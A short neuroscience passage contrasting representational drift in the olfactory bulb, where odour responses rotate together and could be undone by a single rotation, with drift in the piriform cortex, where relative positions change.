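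*How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports drift in the bulb over about a week, but the responses to different odours rotated together and kept their relative positions. A later brain region could in principle undo this drift with a single rotation, as a Procrustes map does for a probe. Schoonover and colleagues found that the relative positions also changed in the piriform cortex, so one rotation would not be enough there.
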